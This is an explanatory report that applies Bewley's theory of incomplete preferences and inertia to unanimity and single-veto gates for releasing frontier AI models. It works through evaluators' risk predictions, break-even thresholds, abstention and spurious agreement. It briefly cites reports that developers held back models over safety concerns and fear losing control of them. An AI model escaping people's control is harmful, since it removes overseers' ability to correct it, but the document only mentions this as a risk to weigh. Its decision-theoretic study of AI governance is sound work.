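# Unanimity and Single-Veto Rules for Releasing Frontier AI Models: What Bewley's Model of Incomplete Preferences Predicts About Inaction

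## What does Bewley's model say, and what has it to do with releasing an AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A company that has trained one has to decide whether to release it for use outside the company, and much of that decision depends on how likely the model is to contribute to severe harm. Nobody knows that likelihood, and the people who test such models disagree about it, so a developer or regulator needs a rule for turning conflicting judgements into one decision. Under the strictest rules, a single worried tester can stop a release.

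In 1986, Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale University, proposed a theory of choice that has the same form. Bewley's decision maker holds several probability distributions and abandons the current course only for an alternative that is better under all of them.

### The decision and five evaluators

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli said the decision was right, and that no one could tell from the public information how likely this particular model was to cause harm. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more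 than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem of controlling these models is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

In this report, an *evaluator* is any person, team or organisation that judges how dangerous a model would be if released. An evaluator's *risk prediction* is the probability it gives to a specified severe harm if the developer releases the model. A risk prediction means little unless the harm is closely specified. In an example from *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026), the harm is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029. The forecast is conditional on OpenAI deploying a model called GPT-7 with general access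 before June 1, 2028 and without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and access to GPT-7 must be a substantial contributing factor in the incident. Abaluck's evaluators are AI forecasting systems, which a public agency would run with access to the developers' code and training runs. A high enough forecast would trigger regulatory action. He leaves open how high it must be, and he gives no rule for when evaluators' forecasts of the same event differ.

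That missing rule is a *release gate*, which turns evaluators' judgements into a decision to release or hold. Under a *unanimity gate*, the developer releases only if every evaluator's risk prediction is below a threshold. Under a *single-veto rule*, the developer releases unless an evaluator objects, and the objector need not give a number. Neither is common. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that it is unclear who at these companies makes the final decision or has a right of veto.

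Suppose that releasing a model yields a utility of 1 if no catastrophe follows and −999 if one does, where utility measures how good or bad an outcome is. The catastrophe is then 999 times as bad as an uneventful release is good. Suppose also that holding the model back yields 0, a simplification that people dispute. Five evaluators, A to E, estimate the risk of catastrophe at 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.4 per cent.

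### One prior or several

The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the risk of catastrophe is p, release has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−999) = 1 − 1000p. Holding has an expected utility of 0 for any p.

| Evaluator | Risk prediction | Expected utility of release | Better option |
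|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 0.8 | release |
| B | 0.04% | 0.6 | release |
| C | 0.05% | 0.5 | release |
| D | 0.08% | 0.2 | release |
| E | 0.4% | −3 | hold |

The answer flips at a risk of 0.1 per cent, the *break-even risk*.

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Here there are only two states, that release would lead to catastrophe or that it would not, so a prior is a single risk prediction. Each of the five evaluators has one and can easily choose alone, but choosing on behalf of all five is harder.

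In 1954 Leonard Savage gave axioms for preferences under uncertainty, and in 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a simpler version. Anyone who satisfies either set acts as if maximising expected utility with exactly one prior. Most of the axioms require some kind of consistency, but *completeness* requires that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or regards them as equally good, so "I cannot tell" is not allowed. A decision maker who listens to A and to E and then has to satisfy completeness must settle on a single number, even if there is no good reason to choose it over nearby numbers.

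Bewley's doubts about this go back to a distinction made by the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. In the first chapter, he makes the stronger claim that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". Aviation is close to Knight's risk. There are a great many flights, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can set an acceptable frequency for catastrophic accidents. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with the uneven thresholds of AI developers. Frontier models are few, and each differs from the last. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that there are no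 relevant historical data for some harms, such as people losing control of an AI system.

A Bayesian, someone who always works from one prior, would say that people should use the best probability estimate available and maximise expected utility, whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. Knight came close to agreeing. He wrote that when only an individual instance is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on those. Bewley thinks it does affect conduct, and he concedes that it may be unfair to name his theory after Knight.

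### What the theorem states

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops completeness from the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann and keeps the rest. He keeps them because they have some normative justification, "not because I believe them". In his view, it would be foolish to violate these axioms when people know the probabilities and the lotteries repeat often. He sees no such argument for completeness when people do not know the probabilities.

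Take a finite set of states. An option is a list of payoffs in utility, one for each state, so that release is (−999, 1) and holding is (0, 0), with the catastrophe state first. Write x ≻ y for "the decision maker prefers x to y". Bewley's six assumptions are, in plain words:

- The preference between x and y, given that the true state lies in some subset B, depends only on their payoffs in B.
- More is better. If x pays at least as much as y in every state and more in some state, then x ≻ y.
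- The preference is transitive, and nobody prefers an option to itself.
- A strict preference survives sufficiently small changes in the payoffs.
- Mixing x and y in the same proportion with any third option z leaves their ranking as it was. This is the *independence* axiom.
- Events with objectively known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing heads, count at those probabilities.

Theorem 1 then delivers a closed convex set P of priors such that

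x ≻ y if and only if E_p[x] > E_p[y] for every prior p in P,

where E_p[x] is the expected utility of x under p. The same holds conditional on any event. Every prior in P gives the coin its known probability, and none gives any state a probability of zero, so an evaluator who called catastrophe strictly impossible would not fit. A ranking of this form is a *Bewley preference*.

The proof starts with the set K of all options that the decision maker prefers to getting zero in every state. By independence, only the difference between two options matters, so x ≻ y exactly when x − y is in K. The axioms also make K a cone, meaning that multiplying a member by a positive number, or adding two members together, gives another member. K is convex and open, and it does not contain zero. By a separation theorem of Minkowski's, such a cone consists of exactly the options that have positive expected utility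 under every member of some set of probability distributions, and that set is P. If preferences are also complete, P contains only one prior, and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) also describes completeness as the only difference between the two theories.

A set of priors is "convex" if it contains every weighted average of any two priors in it. The five separate risk predictions are not a convex set, but the whole interval from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent is. Both give the same ranking in this example. The expected utility of release is a straight line in p, so an option that is better at both ends of the interval is better everywhere in between. B, C and D could therefore move their predictions anywhere inside the interval without changing the ranking.

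Four priors in the example favour release and one favours holding. Neither option has the higher expected utility under every prior, so the two are *unranked* under the Bewley preference.

Recent work usually writes the condition with a weak inequality. In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), option f is at least as good as g when the smallest value of f's expected utility minus g's, across all the priors, is zero or more. Replacing "smallest" with "largest" gives what Lehrer and Teper called justifiable preferences, under which one favourable prior is enough. That rule is complete but need not be transitive. Under it, A's prediction alone would justify the release and E's alone would justify holding, so the two options would count as equally good.

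The set P captures doubt about probabilities only. Bewley's second theorem deals with options that are lotteries over outcomes, and it derives the utilities from the preferences too. He assumes there that preferences are complete once the state is fixed, which gives one utility function for all the priors. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the case of several priors and one utility function *indecisiveness in beliefs*, and the case of one prior and several utility functions *indecisiveness in tastes*. The five evaluators are indecisive in beliefs because they all accept the −999. If D thought a catastrophe ten times as bad as C did, Bewley's theorems would not cover the dispute.

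Bewley's model also differs from a release gate in that it describes one individual who considers all the priors at once, while a gate has several people with one prior each. It is natural to extend the model from an individual to a group, and Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, lists groups among the settings in which incomplete preferences arise.

Hill's main aim, though, is to challenge the independence axiom. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone has drawn a ball fifteen times, putting it back each time, and seen black nine times. One bet on the next ball pays 15 dollars for black and loses 10 for white; a second bet multiplies both sums by 100,000. If a person's utility is proportional to money, independence requires that anyone who prefers the first bet to no bet also prefer the second to no bet. Hill finds it perfectly reasonable,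 with so little evidence, to take the small bet and be undecided about the large one, which could lose a million dollars. He makes the same point about a group. If two leading experts agree that half the balls are black, but opinions in the wider community of experts vary greatly, the group might rely on the two experts for the small bet and not for the large one.

This seems right. Multiplying the 1 and the −999 by a thousand raises the stakes but doesn't change the sign of any entry in the table, so the Bewley preference stays the same. Someone persuaded by Hill would want a release gate to require more evaluators to agree when more is at stake.

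### The case of two states, drawn on paper

Bewley illustrates the theory with a diagram that suits the release decision because that decision has two states. The horizontal axis measures the payoff if release would lead to catastrophe, and the vertical axis measures the payoff if it would not. Each option is a point, with holding at the origin and release 999 units to the left and one unit up.

On this diagram, the indifference lines of someone with a single prior are straight and parallel, with a slope of −p/(1 − p). They prefer any point above the line through x to x. Someone with a set of priors has two such lines through every point, one for the lowest probability of catastrophe in the set and one for the highest. They prefer y to x only if y is above both lines through x. If y is above one and below the other, they don't rank x and y.

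The two lines through the origin have slopes of about −0.0002 and −0.004. At 999 units to the left, their heights are 0.20 and 4.01, and release lies between them at height 1. Release would be better under every prior only if the benefit of an uneventful release exceeded 4.01, and holding would be better under every prior only if that benefit fell below 0.20. If the decision maker were indifferent between the two options, any small increase in the benefit would make release better. Here even tripling the benefit leaves the options unranked, and this insensitivity to small improvements distinguishes unranked options from equally good ones.

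The two extreme values, 0.02 and 0.4 per cent, are the *lower* and *upper probability* of catastrophe. Bewley defines them by the prices at which the decision maker would trade. If a contract pays 1 in the catastrophe state, the decision maker will buy it at any price below the lower probability, 0.0002, and sell it at any price above the upper probability, 0.004. At prices in between, the decision maker will do neither. A Bayesian would have the same buying and selling price.

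For a gamble that wins in one state and loses in the other, the test is a single sum, the gain times its lower probability minus the loss times its upper probability. (The sentence in Bewley's text reverses these probabilities, but he calls the weighting conservative, which it is only in this order.) For release the sum is 0.996 × 1 − 0.004 × 999 = −3, which is E's figure in the table. With more than two states, upper and lower probabilities may not determine the preference, because different sets of priors can have the same upper and lower probabilities. An evaluation that separates, say, a biological disaster from a cyberattack would need the whole set of priors.

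### Inertia is a separate assumption

The theorem leaves release and holding unranked, so nothing so far implies a decision to hold. A developer could release the model because four out of five evaluators were in favour, or because the chief executive liked the product, without going against the preference. Bewley does assume that people never choose an option when another is better under every prior, but this assumption rules out neither release nor holding.

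The decision maker holds because of a second assumption, which Bewley calls the *inertia assumption*. One option is the *status quo*, and the decision maker leaves it only for an option they prefer. Bewley writes that inertia is consistent with rationality but "not a consequence of rationality", and that without it, choices among incomparable options would be arbitrary. He works out three versions of the assumption, which differ in what counts as the status quo.

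The two parts of the theory, incompleteness and inertia, do not have equal support. Incompleteness follows from rejecting one contestable axiom, and it has a theorem behind it. The inaction comes from inertia, which Bewley defends more modestly. He grants that it may sound "conservative and boring", but says it simplifies life by making changes of plan less frequent. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that a panel of disagreeing evaluators *ought* to hold a model back is relying on inertia, and has to explain why holding it back needs no justification when releasing it does. Some other ways of handling many priors need no status quo. The maxmin rule, for instance, ranks options by their lowest expected utility and so ranks every pair.

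Inertia answers one standard objection to incomplete preferences. People who choose haphazardly among unranked options may give up A for B minus a little money, then B for C, then C for A, and lose a little each round. Economists call this a money pump. A person who moves only to options they prefer to their current one cannot fall into it, because each move raises expected utility under every prior, so no sequence of moves can return to its starting point.

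For his economic applications, Bewley needs only one direction of Theorem 1, namely that if x is preferred to y, then x has a higher expected utility under every prior. In this weaker form, agreement among all the priors is necessary for a change but may not be sufficient. A release gate that required low risk predictions from every evaluator and also some further condition would still fit.

### What Bewley wanted the theory for

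Bewley developed the model partly to explain why people rarely bet with each other. If two Bayesians have the same goals, options and information but make different decisions, then under standard conditions they must have different priors, and people with different priors should be willing to bet with each other. Evaluator A puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.02 per cent and E puts it at 0.4 per cent, so both should be happy for A to sell E a contract on the catastrophe for 0.1 per cent of the payout, since both expect to profit. Yet Bewley observes that betting is uncommon outside casinos and race tracks, while disagreement over joint decisions is part of everyday life. The usual explanation is that each side suspects the other of knowing something, but Bewley finds this hard to reconcile with how fond people are of their own decisions. If each person instead has a range of probabilities,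 two people will bet only when the lowest probability in one range exceeds the highest in the other, which is presumably rare.

Bewley's other motive was to explain wages, and he writes that "exasperation and defeat" led him to the theory after he had tried to account for rigid wages, layoffs and long-term contracts with the usual tools of private information and risk aversion. In his sketch of an explanation, a firm's owners and employees have the same facts and agree on what a fair division of its income would be, but the firm's prospects are so hard to assess that they cannot tell what this standard implies for this year's wage. Honest people could disagree about it, and no outsider could say who was right. That leaves room for posturing, and it takes the threat of strikes and lockouts to keep the posturing in check, so bargaining is expensive and becomes more so as the prospects become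 vaguer. Both sides then do well to bargain rarely and settle on something simple, such as last year's wage adjusted for productivity and the cost of living. He suggests that the theory may also explain why many kinds of insurance do not exist and why so many private investors fail to diversify. He does not take any of this as proof that people behave as the theory describes, and he leaves that question to empirical work.

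Bewley acknowledges that his theory often fails to predict a choice. A person's preferences determine which options no other option beats, and which of those the person prefers to the status quo, but several options may meet both conditions. If the developer can only release or hold, and holding is the status quo, the prediction is definite. It is no longer definite once the developer can also consider partial releases. Suppose it could offer the model to a few hundred vetted customers, with payoffs of 0.3 if all goes well and −49.7 if not, or to a few dozen, with payoffs of 0.2 and −9.8. Both are better than holding under all five priors, so the developer will not hold. The wider offer is better by A's prior (0.29 against 0.198) and the narrower one is better by E's (0.16 against 0.10), so the theory does not determine which one the developer picks. In Bewley's first version of inertia,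 whichever it picks becomes the new status quo, and the developer then stays there. Bewley accepts that one may see this indeterminacy as a defect, since theories should explain as much as possible, but he suspects that it is a real feature of how people decide.

Bewley claims little originality for the mathematics. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) had already developed a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard utility theory without assuming that people can compare any two options, and Bewley describes his own representation theorems as essentially interpretations of Aumann's. The statistician Cedric Smith had presented the content of Theorem 1 informally in 1961, and Peter Williams and Peter Walley later made it precise. Bewley's paper first circulated in November 1986 as a discussion paper of Yale's Cowles Foundation, and a journal published it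 in 2002 with only minor editorial changes. He did think his emphasis on inertia was new. The statisticians had taken for granted that people accept a gamble only if they prefer it to no gamble. Bewley thought this assumption was crucial, but he had found nobody who stated it openly or defended it.

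## Is a unanimity gate or a single veto the same rule as Bewley's?

A unanimity gate leads to the same releases as Bewley's theory if the threshold equals the break-even risk, the evaluators all judge the same harm, and they agree on how bad it would be. A single-veto rule can also match the theory, but only if an evaluator who cannot decide counts as objecting.

The match itself takes one line of algebra. Let B be the utility of an uneventful release and L the size of the loss if a catastrophe follows, with holding still worth 0. (This B has nothing to do with evaluator B.) At a risk prediction of p, release has an expected utility of

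(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L),

which is positive exactly when p is below B/(B + L). That fraction is the break-even risk, and with B = 1 and L = 999 it is 1/1000, or 0.1 per cent. A Bewley preference puts release above holding if and only if release has the higher expected utility under every prior, and so if and only if every risk prediction is below B/(B + L). A unanimity gate with its threshold at that point imposes the same test. When the test fails, the inertia assumption keeps the developer at the status quo, which here is holding. (If holding carried risks of its own, the formula would change.)

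An evaluator who predicts exactly 0.1 per cent is indifferent. Under Bewley's strict inequality, this evaluator blocks the release, which fits a gate that requires predictions below the threshold. The weak inequality in more recent papers fits a gate that accepts predictions at or below the threshold.

### A panel as a single decision maker

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat a board of experts this way, with examples of climate scientists advising the European Union and epidemiologists advising a prime minister. If the experts share one utility function, they differ only in their probabilities, so each expert is represented by a prior and the board by a set of priors. The unanimity rule is then a Bewley preference, and every expert has a veto because a single dissent breaks unanimity.

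The five predictions rank release and holding just as the whole interval between them does. In the same way, any panel ranks two options x and y as the full set of weighted averages of its priors would, however many states there are. Expected utility is linear in the prior, so for priors p₁, …, pₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1,

E[x − y] under the averaged prior = w₁E_p₁[x − y] + … + wₙE_pₙ[x − y].

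If every term on the right is positive, the left side is positive too. So any option that all the original members prefer is also better under every weighted average of their beliefs. A developer could therefore add or dismiss an evaluator whose beliefs are a mixture of the other members' beliefs without changing any ranking. In the example, E alone decides whether the release passes.

With more than two options, the equivalence depends on what the evaluators vote on. *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, a set of lecture slides from 2012, considers a team with a common utility function and proposes that the team reject any option that every member finds unacceptable. The slides note that with two options, this is the familiar rule that the team prefers whatever everyone prefers. With more than two, all members may reject an option even though there is no single alternative that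 they all prefer to it.

The partial releases from the previous section show how. Suppose that the panel consists of A and E, and that the developer can release the model fully, offer it to a few hundred vetted customers, or offer it to a few dozen. A ranks full release first (0.8) and E ranks the few dozen first (0.16), so neither would vote for the few hundred. But A prefers the few hundred to the few dozen, and E prefers the few hundred to full release. No option is therefore better than the few hundred under both priors, and Bewley's theory allows the developer to choose it. Adding D to the panel does not change the Bewley preference, because D's prior lies between the other two. But D would vote for the few hundred, which ranks first at D's risk of 0.08 per cent, with 0.26 against 0.2 for full release. A vote on the best option can therefore depend on moderate evaluators who do not affect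 the Bewley preference.

### Silence and abstention

"Every evaluator clears the release" and "no evaluator objects" are logically equivalent if every evaluator must answer and an objection means a prediction at or above the threshold. Because E predicts 0.4 per cent, the developer withholds the release under either rule.

Suppose instead that E submits nothing, and the other four predictions are all below 0.1 per cent. The developer still holds under a unanimity gate, because a required clearance is missing, but releases under a single-veto rule. The rules therefore differ in whether they treat a missing response as a refusal or as consent, and this matters most when the evaluator who doesn't respond is the worried one.

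There are arguments for both readings of abstention. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* takes it as a sign that the voter does not expect to be worse off if the proposal passes, and a single-veto rule treats it the same way. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that people who withhold judgement have some reason for not calling one option better and that a group should not ignore that reason.

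In Kurata and Nakamura's model, each person has their own set of priors. An evaluator might put the risk between 0.05 and 0.3 per cent, a range that includes the threshold, and so be unable to clear or reject the release. If the group's Bewley preference uses all its members' priors, its set includes this whole range. The group then does not prefer release, because 0.3 per cent is above the threshold. A single-veto rule therefore matches Bewley's only if "I cannot tell" counts as an objection.

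Under the usual principle of unanimity, which economists call the *Pareto principle*, a group should find X at least as good as Y if every member does. Kurata and Nakamura add the *Pareto\* principle*, under which the group should not find X at least as good as Y if no member does. Suppose that all five evaluators give the range from 0.05 to 0.3 per cent and, being unsure, raise no objection. Under a single-veto rule the release goes ahead even though no evaluator has found it at least as good as holding, which looks like a serious flaw in the rule.

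The same principle counts against treating doubt as rejection. None of these five evaluators ranks holding at least as good as release, so the group should not rank it that way either. If the developer replaced each range with its midpoint, 0.175 per cent, it would firmly reject release even though no evaluator had done so. Kurata and Nakamura point out that when everyone is undecided between two options, no complete group ranking can satisfy their principle.

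However, an evaluator may abstain because they ran out of time or know nothing about the harm in question, rather than because they are in doubt. Such an evaluator may have no considered range of probabilities. If the developer assigned them every probability from 0 to 1, no model would ever pass. A workable rule would need separate answers for "cannot tell" and "did not assess", and someone would have to decide whether a panel is complete when part of it is unassessed. The rule would also depend on evaluators abstaining honestly, and they may have strategic reasons not to.

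### Two situations that both end in a hold

A unanimity gate has two outcomes, while a Bewley preference distinguishes three situations:

| Risk predictions | Bewley preference | Decision under the gate |
|---|---|---|
| All below 0.1% | release above holding | release |
| All above 0.1% | holding above release | hold |
| Some below, some above | unranked | hold |

Bewley notes that "x is not preferred to y" does not imply "y is preferred to x". Someone who sees only that a developer has held a model back cannot tell whether the evaluators agreed it was too dangerous or merely failed to agree it was safe enough. The developer can find out by asking the reverse question, whether every prediction is *above* 0.1 per cent. For the five evaluators, the answer to both questions is no.

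The distinction affects what the developer may claim. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses cases where some people prefer one policy and the rest reserve judgement. If four evaluators favour release and E cannot decide, nobody on the panel judges holding to be at least as good as release. By the Pareto\* principle, the group should not judge it to be so either. The developer may still hold because of inertia, but it would be wrong to announce that its evaluators judged release worse than holding.

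A developer that treats every split as a judgement in favour of holding is following the maxmin rule. Bastianello and colleagues restate a theorem of Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, which shows that, for a given Bewley preference, maxmin with the same set of priors is the only complete ranking that satisfies two axioms. *Consistency* requires the complete ranking to agree with the Bewley preference wherever that preference ranks two options. *Default to certainty* requires it to put a sure outcome above an uncertain option whenever the evaluators do not all find the uncertain option at least as good. In the example, release has a lowest expected utility of −3 and holding has 0, so maxmin ranks holding higher.

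An outsider who sees only yes-or-no release decisions could not tell whether a developer follows Bewley's rule or maxmin. The rules give different results once partial releases are possible. Maxmin selects release to the few dozen customers over release to the few hundred, because its lowest expected utility is 0.16 rather than 0.10, while Bewley's theory leaves the two unranked.

Maxmin is also not the only way to complete the ranking. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) show in *Robust Social Decisions* that nearly any reasonable completion scores each option by a weighted sum of its lowest and highest expected utilities, where the weight on the lowest measures caution and may vary between options. Release has a lowest expected utility of −3 and a highest of 0.8, so with a weight of α on the lowest, its score is 0.8 − 3.8α, which is positive if α is below about 0.21. A developer with that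 little caution would release over E's objection, and the evaluators' predictions do not determine how cautious to be.

### The threshold has to be the break-even risk

Suppose E leaves the panel and the developer sets the threshold at 0.05 per cent. Neither C's prediction of 0.05 per cent nor D's of 0.08 per cent is below the threshold, so the developer holds. But release is better than holding under all four remaining priors, with an expected utility of 0.2 even under D's. Bewley's theory therefore rules out holding, by the assumption often called *maximality*.

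A threshold that is too loose causes the opposite problem. With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, all five of the original evaluators clear the release, including E, under whose prior it is worth −3, so it goes ahead although it is unranked. It would also go ahead if all five had predicted 0.3 per cent, even though it would then be worth −2 under every prior, which is worse than holding.

These verdicts take the values 1 and −999 as given. Any threshold t is the break-even risk when the loss from a catastrophe is (1 − t)/t times the benefit of an uneventful release. A threshold of 0.05 per cent is right for someone who thinks a catastrophe is 1,999 times as bad as an uneventful release is good. So a strict gate may simply reflect a graver view of catastrophe than the developer has stated. But Bewley's theory rules out using one threshold while professing values that imply another.

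The risk threshold must also change with the model's benefit. If the next model has a benefit of 5 and the loss remains 999, the break-even risk rises to 5/1004, or about 0.5 per cent. All five evaluators, including E, would now favour release, but a gate that kept the old threshold of 0.1 per cent would still block it because of E's prediction.

Safety limits in other industries often look like fixed numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit is the same however valuable the flight is. For AI, they argue, whoever sets a risk threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty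 in all of these. A unanimity gate is a strict decision rule based solely on risk thresholds, a kind of rule they advise against because AI risk estimates are still too unreliable.

They also warn that thresholds give people a reason to produce artificially low estimates, which offers a possible defence of a strict threshold. If the developer believes that true risks are about twice what evaluators report, a threshold of 0.05 per cent on reported risk is the same as 0.1 per cent on corrected risk. The gate then matches Bewley's rule for the corrected priors. This defence requires some evidence about the size of the bias, because otherwise the margin is a guess.

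### Separate hazards that add up

Developers may well divide the work of evaluation by hazard. Suppose one evaluator assesses biological attacks, another cyberattacks and a third loss of control over the model, and each predicts a risk of 0.05 per cent for its own hazard. Each risk is below the threshold of 0.1 per cent, so all three evaluators approve release. But the probability of a catastrophe is 0.15 per cent if at most one of the three can occur, and only slightly lower if they are independent. Either way, release has an expected utility of about −0.5, which is worse than holding.

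The algebra at the start of the section does not apply here, because the three numbers are parts of one prior rather than three separate priors. A prior assigns a probability to every state of the world, and each specialist has supplied only one part. Together, the numbers give a total risk of 0.15 per cent, which no one on the panel has compared with the threshold.

The developer could cap each hazard at a third of the allowance, about 0.033 per cent. This keeps the total below 0.1 per cent but is stricter than necessary. Hazards of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 per cent add up to only 0.07, yet the first would block the release. Adding up the highest prediction for each hazard can also be too strict, because the result may be a combination that no team believes. For example, two teams might each assess all three hazards, with one predicting 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 per cent and the other 0.01, 0.01 and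 0.05. Both totals are 0.07, so both teams favour release, and so does every average of their beliefs. But the highest predictions add up to 0.11, which would block the release.

A unanimity gate or single veto matches Bewley's rule only if every evaluator predicts the total risk, using the specialists' figures as inputs if necessary. The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" to be acceptable.

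### Approval for incompatible reasons

So far the evaluators have agreed that a catastrophe is worth −999. A single-veto rule does not require this, because an evaluator can decline to object without giving either a probability or a value. Take two new evaluators, F and G, who both think an uneventful release is worth 1:

| | Loss | Break-even risk | Risk prediction | Expected utility of release |
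|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 199 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| G | 999 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Average of F and G | 599 | 0.17% | 0.225% | −0.35 |

F approves the release because F thinks the catastrophe would be relatively mild, and G approves because G thinks it is very unlikely, though each disputes the other's reason. Neither objects, so the developer releases. But a group that averaged their probabilities and their losses would reject the release. With F's probability and G's values, release is worth −3.

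The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this sort *spurious unanimity*. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2016) gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience and change little else. Mongin holds that an international organisation should not use this unanimity to justify funding the bridge. In his view, a preference is not itself a reason, so an observer has to look at people's reasons for it, and here those reasons contradict each other.

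Mongin thinks the conflict leaves open whether the observer should oppose the bridge, unless the observer has some further principle for settling the question. The averages in the table call for the same caution, because equal weights are only one possible way to combine F's and G's views. If G's views get nine times the weight of F's, the risk becomes 0.085 per cent and the loss 919, and release is worth about 0.22, so the group approves after all. F and G also differ less than Mongin's villagers do, since both regard a catastrophe as terrible and disagree only about how terrible.

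Danan and colleagues compare tests for telling genuine agreement from spurious agreement, and two of them give different answers here. The first, from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, accepts a unanimous preference if everyone would still have it under at least one shared probability. F and G pass because both would approve at a risk of 0.05 per cent. The second, from Gayer and colleagues, requires everyone to keep the preference under everyone else's beliefs as well. G fails because G would not approve at F's 0.4 per cent. This stricter test is closer in spirit to a Bewley gate, where a release has to be better under every belief that someone on the panel holds.

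A unanimity gate with one numerical threshold avoids the problem. If every evaluator must use a threshold of 0.1 per cent, F's prediction of 0.4 blocks the release whatever F thinks of the loss. The evaluators then only estimate probabilities, leaving the value judgements to whoever sets the threshold. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it.

Agreement on the gate itself may still be spurious. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group that unanimously adopts a two-thirds rule for approving an amendment because supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Similarly, optimists about AI might accept a single-veto rule because they expect no veto, while pessimists might accept it because they expect one.

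### What the theorems permit a group to do

F and G could try to agree on a ranking of all possible options, not just on this release. In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed that when two Bayesians differ in both probabilities and utilities but share at least one strict preference, the only Bayesian rankings that respect all their shared strict preferences are the two they started with, so there is no Bayesian compromise between them. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, their follow-up, lets the value of a prize depend on the state of the world, but a compromise still exists only under very restrictive conditions.

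Danan and colleagues ask whether Bewley preferences offer a way out, for individuals and for the group. They assume that tastes are diverse in a specific sense: for each person there are two sure outcomes that this person ranks and everyone else finds equally good. (Lotteries with known odds count as sure outcomes here.) F and G satisfy this, since a lottery with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe is as good as holding for G and better than holding for F. Their first theorem then states that a group respects every unanimous preference if and only if

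- its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and
- its set of priors lies in the intersection of the sets of all members with positive weight.

In their example, the French government thinks the probability of severe global warming under some policy is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government thinks it is between 40 and 60 per cent. The European Commission must then use probabilities between 40 and 50 per cent. Members with different values can thus form a group ranking, but only if their beliefs overlap. F and G each have a single prior, and the two priors differ, so their beliefs do not overlap and either F or G must get a weight of zero.

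The overlap condition works against a cautious gate because it gives the group a smaller set of priors than its members have, so the group leaves fewer options unranked. It also favours members who appear more precise. If F gave a range of 0.04 to 0.4 per cent and G insisted on exactly 0.05 per cent, the group would have to adopt G's number. Danan and colleagues remark that someone with a single prior either has no weight or forces their certainty on everyone.

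Later results make the condition look even more fragile. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* lets people regard some priors as more plausible than others. Each prior p has a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible priors, and x is at least as good as y if E_p[x] + c(p) ≥ E_p[y] for every p. A group can then give everyone positive weight only if they all share a most plausible prior. Overlapping ranges of priors are not enough. If two people's most plausible priors differ even slightly, with none in common, someone in the group gets zero weight.

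Kurata and Nakamura find that it is even harder for a group to avoid drawing a conclusion that none of its members draws. Suppose a reform would give one politician, Ann, 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and would give another, Bob, the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Both put the probability of state A between 0.2 and 0.8. The reform is worth 10 to Ann at 0.8 and 10 to Bob at 0.2, so neither concludes that the status quo is at least as good. By the Pareto\* principle, the group must not conclude it either. But the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that averaged them would prefer the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse, a group that satisfies Pareto\* can give weight to more than one person's tastes only if those people all have the same single prior.

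These theorems concern every agreement over every possible option, far more than a release gate has to handle. A developer can respect F and G's shared approval of one release without a consistent ranking of everything else. But it cannot present its single-veto rule as expressing one group preference in which F's and G's values both count.

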